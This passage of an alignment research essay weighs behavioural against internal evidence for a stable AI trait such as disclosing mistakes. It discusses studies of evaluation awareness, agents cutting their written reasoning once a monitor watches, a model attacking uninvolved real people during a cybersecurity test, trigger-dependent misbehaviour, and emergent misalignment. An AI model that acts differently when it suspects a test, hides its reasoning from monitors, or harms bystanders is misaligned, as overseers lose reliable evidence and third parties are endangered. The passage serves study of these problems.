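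Shapiro adds the dilemma that two mechanisms either share most of the properties that matter for a task, in which case they aren't really different realisations, or share few, in which case hardly any interesting generalisation covers both. For example, four honest habits with nothing else in common would support only the generalisation that the model discloses its errors in these four contexts, which we already knew from its behaviour.

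Shapiro and Thomas Polger later proposed a strict test for true multiple realisation. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and those differences must contribute to what the systems have in common, not just to how they differ. Polger and Shapiro apply the test to an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ones. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the unusual wiring produced a somewhat different kind of vision, not the same kind by other means.

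By this test, a separate mechanism for Swahili that misses half the errors the English one catches would not be a second realisation of the same value. A stronger candidate would be a mechanism that works differently but responds to the same errors at the same rate and ignores the same irrelevant details. Polger and Shapiro think such cases exist but are fairly rare.

Their test may be too strict for systems with built-in redundancy. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that it would probably exclude many biological cases in which an organism maintains a function after its usual mechanism changes. Language models also have backup parts that become active when another part fails. A backup that only partly restores the function would probably fail the test, but it would be odd to say the model had acquired a second trait.

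### When two mechanisms count as one

Researchers who agree to compare mechanisms at the same grain must still specify that grain. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* argues that it is unclear what coarser and finer would mean for the parts of a brain. For a language model, one could require the same direction across contexts, or only the same procedure.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for the same procedure that doesn't require anyone to know what the procedure is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that have no effect on how it does a task. They then check how often a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If a and b are these shares for the two models, then

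congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|

If both models use the same procedure, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variant. Both shares are then about 0.5, and the congruity is 1. If each model is always more similar to its own variant, both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 models for each of six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged only 0.01. Whether two ways of sorting are "the same" therefore depends on how broadly one defines sameness, and a score of 0.43 doesn't settle it. Sun and Toneva define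 sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results.

The test also gave sensible results on real language models. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism to complete a sentence about Mary and John, and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. Average congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar.

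That comparison within one model could be adapted to compare English chats with agent reports. But high congruity would be weaker evidence than the one-trait claim needs, because the measure ignores differences that a linear transformation can remove. Like RSA, it can therefore be high even when two contexts share no direction, and retraining the English feature might then leave the agent unchanged. Finding two copies of one procedure would be enough to understand how disclosure works, but not to change it everywhere at once.

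### Whose value is it?

So far the model has been the thing that has the value, but that isn't the only possibility. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity should count as the bearer of a language model's mental states, if it has any. The question also arises for a value in the thinner sense of a lasting tendency. They defend three candidates:

- the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation
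- the instance-persona, which is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active
- the model-persona, which is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation

If the value belongs to a virtual instance, the English and Swahili chats involve two individuals. A difference in mechanism between them would resemble Putnam's comparison of species, except that the two have identical weights. If the value belongs to a model-persona, the same assistant takes part in both chats, and the difference would be multiple realisation within one system. The model-persona fits the idea of a lasting tendency better, since a virtual instance may exist for only a few messages.

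The choice matters most for the gruff ship's purser. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which are stable profiles of values and traits, from the roles a persona plays. They cite a study in which the assistant still refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. If the purser is only a role, its silence about a wrong sum is evidence against the assistant's honesty. If the model has switched to another persona, its silence may not be evidence about the assistant at all.

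This distinction needs a boundary between personas, and the evidence for one is incomplete. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas occupy separate regions of activation space, which a model tends to settle into and stay in. They find partial evidence for three such regions, one each for the assistant, a malicious persona, and a persona that claims to be conscious. If there are no such regions, personas blend into one another, and there is no principled point at which the purser stops being the assistant.

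Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists within a conversation. They took a chat in which Qwen3-32B had come to claim consciousness and edited the information the model had stored from its own earlier replies, shifting it along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

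This preliminary result from one conversation suggests that stored activations help keep a persona stable. Separate chats in English and Swahili share no stored activations. If the assistant is equally honest in both, the explanation must be something the chats do share, such as the model's weights and any common system prompt.

In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the assistant end of the axis only while it wrote its replies, and its activations on the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that on those messages the axis represents the user's character instead of the model's. Researchers who compare a persona's values between contexts should therefore take activations from the text the model wrote. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference between an English-speaking user and a Swahili-speaking one for a difference in the assistant.

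## Is shared internal structure better evidence of a stable trait than agreement in behaviour?

Agreement in behaviour and shared internal structure are both evidence that one feature produces a value in every context. The strength of each depends on how likely it would be if the model instead had separate habits for different contexts.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports the one-trait claim:

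ratio = P(result if there is one trait) / P(result if there are several habits)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In an invented example, a researcher starts with even odds on whether a model's disclosure of its mistakes reflects one trait or several separate habits. The researcher first finds that the model discloses its mistakes about equally often in English chats, Swahili chats and status reports. This is very likely if there is one trait, but it is also fairly likely if there are several habits, because the developer wants honesty in all of these contexts and trains for it. The researcher then finds that a direction made from the English chats can also be used to read and steer disclosure in the other contexts, and that it works better than directions for confounds and neighbouring values. Several habits would rarely produce this second result.

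| Result | If one trait | If several habits | Ratio | Probability of one trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour agrees | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour disagrees | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Direction transfers, with controls | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Direction fails to transfer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Generic direction transfers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.54 |

The last column treats each result as the only evidence. If behaviour agrees and the direction transfers, and the two results are independent, the odds are 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 to 1, a probability of 5.25/6.25 = 0.84.

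Transfer is much weaker evidence if the direction is generic. A direction for caution, or for whatever a well-behaved assistant does, would probably transfer even if disclosure had a separate cause in each context. The ratio is then only about 1.2, and the probability after both results is 0.64. A generic direction and a specific one could have the same transfer score, so most of the score's value as evidence comes from the controls.

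If behaviour agrees but the direction fails to transfer, the probability that the value is one trait falls to 0.36. In this example, a failed transfer is weaker evidence against one trait than disagreement in behaviour is, because a probe can easily miss a feature that the contexts share.

The two results may not be independent, because training the habits on similar examples could produce both the matching behaviour and the transfer. If a direction transfers in 35% of models with several habits and matching behaviour, instead of 20%, the second ratio falls to 0.7/0.35 = 2 and the final probability falls to 0.75.

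Transfer is also weak evidence for one trait over a shared core with local parts. If the probability of transfer given a shared core is 0.5, the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is only 1.4.

### What behavioural tests can miss

Internal evidence is most useful when two causes produce the same behaviour in every test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can then identify which cause a model has. Activations can be used to distinguish the two causes if they involve systematically different computations, though the paper does not claim that current interpretability tools are good enough for firm guarantees.

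Behavioural tests also miss behaviour that they rarely trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but more common in use. If a share ε of test prompts contains the trigger, m tests will include it mε times on average. Srivastava proves that when mε stays small, no method based on behaviour alone can reliably estimate the risk in use. For example, if one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never including it.

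A probe that detects the model's internal response to the trigger gets round this limit, but the number of samples needed grows with 1/γ², where

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

and α₀ and α₁ are the probe's accuracies on the two kinds of case. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both has a γ of 0.8. One that is right 60% of the time has a γ of 0.2 and needs 16 times as many samples. Researchers therefore have to know how accurate the probe is in the context where they use it, and accuracy often drops in a new context.

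Rare behaviour takes a lot of testing to measure, even when it doesn't depend on a trigger. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Replies to rewordings of one question are not independent, so a test that uses them needs more.

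### When the model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a stable trait if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

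Suppose a model that suspects it is being tested nearly always discloses its mistakes, whether it has one trait or several habits. Agreement in behaviour might then have a probability of 0.95 with one trait and 0.90 with several habits, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Another thousand tests of the same kind would hardly help to tell the two apart.

A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic looked for cases where a model did act on it. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of the test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema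 objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

How much a question looks like a test may sometimes have little effect on a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained small models to give harmful advice and measured how much their other behaviour worsened. Two judge models rated how much each question looked like a test, and across 30 questions these ratings had almost no correlation with the change in behaviour. But the trained models had no evident reason to hide anything, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

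Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the invented example, a failure to disclose in one context would have a probability of 0.05 if the model had one trait and 0.10 if it had several habits, so a failure would halve the odds of one trait, whereas a success would barely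 change them.

### Does suspicion also change the internal measurements?

Shared internal structure can also reflect the model recognising a test, because the model represents that recognition in its activations. Suppose a model sometimes discloses its errors and sometimes conceals them, and discloses more often when it suspects a test. If a researcher finds a direction by comparing activations from chats where it disclosed with those where it concealed, the direction will partly track suspicion. If the chats were in one language and the model recognises tests similarly in Swahili, the direction will transfer to Swahili. Adding it to the activations will also change how often the model discloses, if suspicion causes disclosure. The researcher would have found one feature behind disclosure in both languages, but that feature would represent the suspicion of being tested rather than the value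 under study.

Using pairs of chats that look equally like tests would keep the direction from capturing whether the model classifies a chat as a likely test, but that classification could still affect the experiment. A disclosure feature might change the model's replies only in chats the model classifies this way. The feature would then work in every test but have no benefit for ordinary users.

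Researchers sometimes read a model's activations before it replies. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read them at the last token of prompts that never mention alignment. They chose activations partly so that their measurements would be less sensitive to how models behave in tests. The model has not yet written a reply it could adjust, but it can still recognise a test while reading the prompt.

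A better safeguard is to measure whether the model suspects a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes on the activations that govern the model's decisions, to tell tests from real use. If such a probe beats chance, the information is available to the model, whether or not its behaviour shows it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) pairs probes with a direct question to the model, using the same 400 items for both, half from tests and half from deployment, so a gap between the probe's results and the model's answers can't come from a difference in the items. But Devbunova's experiment suggests that the probe may only be recognising the format of a test.

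Researchers could then steer the model's suspicion up and down and repeat the transfer test for disclosure at each level. If the direction transfers equally well every time, suspicion probably doesn't explain the result. No published study of a value seems to include this check.

### Internal measures depend on behaviour

A model's values affect users only through its behaviour. If a user's expenses contain an error, an internal feature for disclosure helps only if it leads the model to tell them. Behavioural tests also work on closed models and don't require assuming that values are directions in activation space.

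Researchers use a model's behaviour to decide what an internal measure represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made their persona vectors only from text that a judge model had scored highly enough for the trait. Nghiem and colleagues read the layer where steering changed the model's output most, then calibrated their monitor on a judge's ratings of the model's answers. A judge's systematic errors can therefore carry over into the internal measure. The measure can still add information, just as a thermometer calibrated against known temperatures can measure unknown ones, but only where the calibration holds.

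An internal direction can also persist while the behaviour changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a direction for evil formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining and still steered the model after post-training, even though post-training made the model express evil less. A model can therefore have a stable direction without a stable trait, because it may rarely act on that direction.

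Clear internal differences can also have little effect on what a model writes. Jain and colleagues used activations to distinguish three sycophantic personas perfectly. Adding the flattering persona's main directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of that persona's effect, compared with 40% for the conflict-avoidant persona. But removing a persona's directions from its own runs had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer, after allowing for random directions. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so someone tracking only these directions could see them disappear and wrongly expect the sycophancy to disappear too.

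### Predicting behaviour from persona vectors

The dispute would be easier to settle if one kind of evidence clearly predicted behaviour in new contexts better than the other. *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), an influential early study of this question, identified internal directions for character traits. Beckmann and Butlin report that these directions predicted the personality changes caused by training on a narrow task.

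Beckmann and Butlin also explain why this could work. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can in effect add a fixed vector b to the residual stream. If v is a persona vector and

b = αv

then fine-tuning is the same as steering along v with strength α. Measuring how far the activations have moved along v shows how large a dose of the trait the model has received.

This is good evidence that internal shifts carry information about behaviour. It doesn't show that they carry more than a behavioural sample would, because asking the retrained model a few questions would also reveal much of the change.

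Nghiem and colleagues extended the method to seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on datasets, some of which trained them to give harmful advice or write insecure code. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model had moved along the seven directions. They used four datasets to learn to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, then tested the predictions on three others.

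The monitor had to detect dangerous model versions, defined as those that gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. It had an AUROC of 0.989, missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the first dangerous version or an earlier one.

These scores are impressive, but the test was easier than it sounds. One of the three new datasets never made the models misaligned, and it supplied most of the safe versions. The researchers had also calibrated the monitor on the same kind of chat question they used to test it, so only the training data were new. Asking the questions at every step would also have found the point at which a model becomes dangerous, because the answers define that point. The monitor's advantage over doing this is that it uses far fewer resources.

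The result is also limited evidence about honesty in particular. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the movement across the seven traits, and it mainly combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. The other dimensions still mattered for predicting behaviour. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

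*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives broader support. It examined seven pairs of alignment-related concepts and behaviours across models and stages of training. In all seven, changes in the direction for the concept correlated with changes in the behaviour. But a correlation found in one set of tests may not hold in another.

The link can also depend on how developers train the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tests low-rank fine-tuning, which changes a model through a small set of added weights. Removing a persona direction throughout this training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The paper also reports that low-rank training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along the persona axis, but full training on the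 same data did not, and the cosine between the movement and the axis changed sign. A monitor calibrated on one kind of training could therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

Nghiem and colleagues found more agreement between the two kinds of training. In their smaller models, the movements had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 in the dangerous runs. But under full training, the size of the movement levelled off within ten steps, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

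### A direct comparison

Kaplan's experiment comes closest to directly comparing the two kinds of evidence. It used copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. Each copy learned from 6,000 answers to medical questions, and the share of subtly harmful answers varied from copy to copy, between 0% and 100%. Kaplan then tested whether the copies would decline offers of resources, access or influence that their task didn't require, once with written reasoning and once without. The internal measure was movement along the power-seeking direction of Nghiem and colleagues.

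The behaviour columns show the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy that learned only from correct advice. The last column gives the internal shift as a percentage of the shift in the copy that learned only from harmful advice.

| Harmful share | Behaviour with reasoning | Behaviour without reasoning | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
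| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

Someone who tested the 75% copy only with reasoning on would have found it as well behaved as the copy trained on correct advice. But the internal reading showed a large change, which appeared in behaviour as soon as Kaplan switched reasoning off. The internal reading would have given a tester reason to expect behaviour that tests in one context had missed.

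However, Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, in the same setting as the behaviour they matched. A behavioural test in that setting would have revealed the same change. Without reasoning, the 75% copy's behaviour had changed by 30.4 of a possible 42.9 points, or 71%, the same as the internal figure. The internal reading would also have wrongly predicted a sizeable change in the copy's behaviour with reasoning on, just as its behaviour with reasoning on was misleading about the setting without it.

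The internal reading was also less specific to harm. Training on correct advice alone produced a shift about twice the size of the extra shift from harmful content, but it did not make the model's answers to these questions any worse. Only a comparison with the copy trained on correct advice shows how much of the shift is due to harm. Two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points differed by 16% of the full shift, so small differences in the last column mean little.

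Just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the change in the 75% copy's behaviour from 21 points to 5, and it is unclear why. A model might reason its way to a selfish answer and then hide it, but this copy's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests, among other explanations, that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. If the first is right, the apparent single tendency is partly a habit specific to direct answers, and the internal reading measured that habit.

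None of these studies tests whether internal measures predict behaviour in an unseen context better than behavioural samples of the same size. To find out, researchers could train several dozen copies of a model on different mixtures of honest and dishonest examples, and hold back one context, such as the gruff purser. They would first use each copy's disclosure rates in English chats, Swahili chats and status reports to predict how often it admits a mistake as the purser. They would then repeat the prediction after adding the results of transfer and swapping tests in the same three contexts. The internal tests would be better evidence only if they reduced the prediction error more than spending the same effort on extra chats.

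Measurements on the same copies could replace some of the guesses in the first table. Researchers could retrain each copy to keep quiet, using only English chats, and check whether it also kept quiet elsewhere. They could then compare how often a direction had transferred in the copies where the change spread and in the copies where the change stayed in English.
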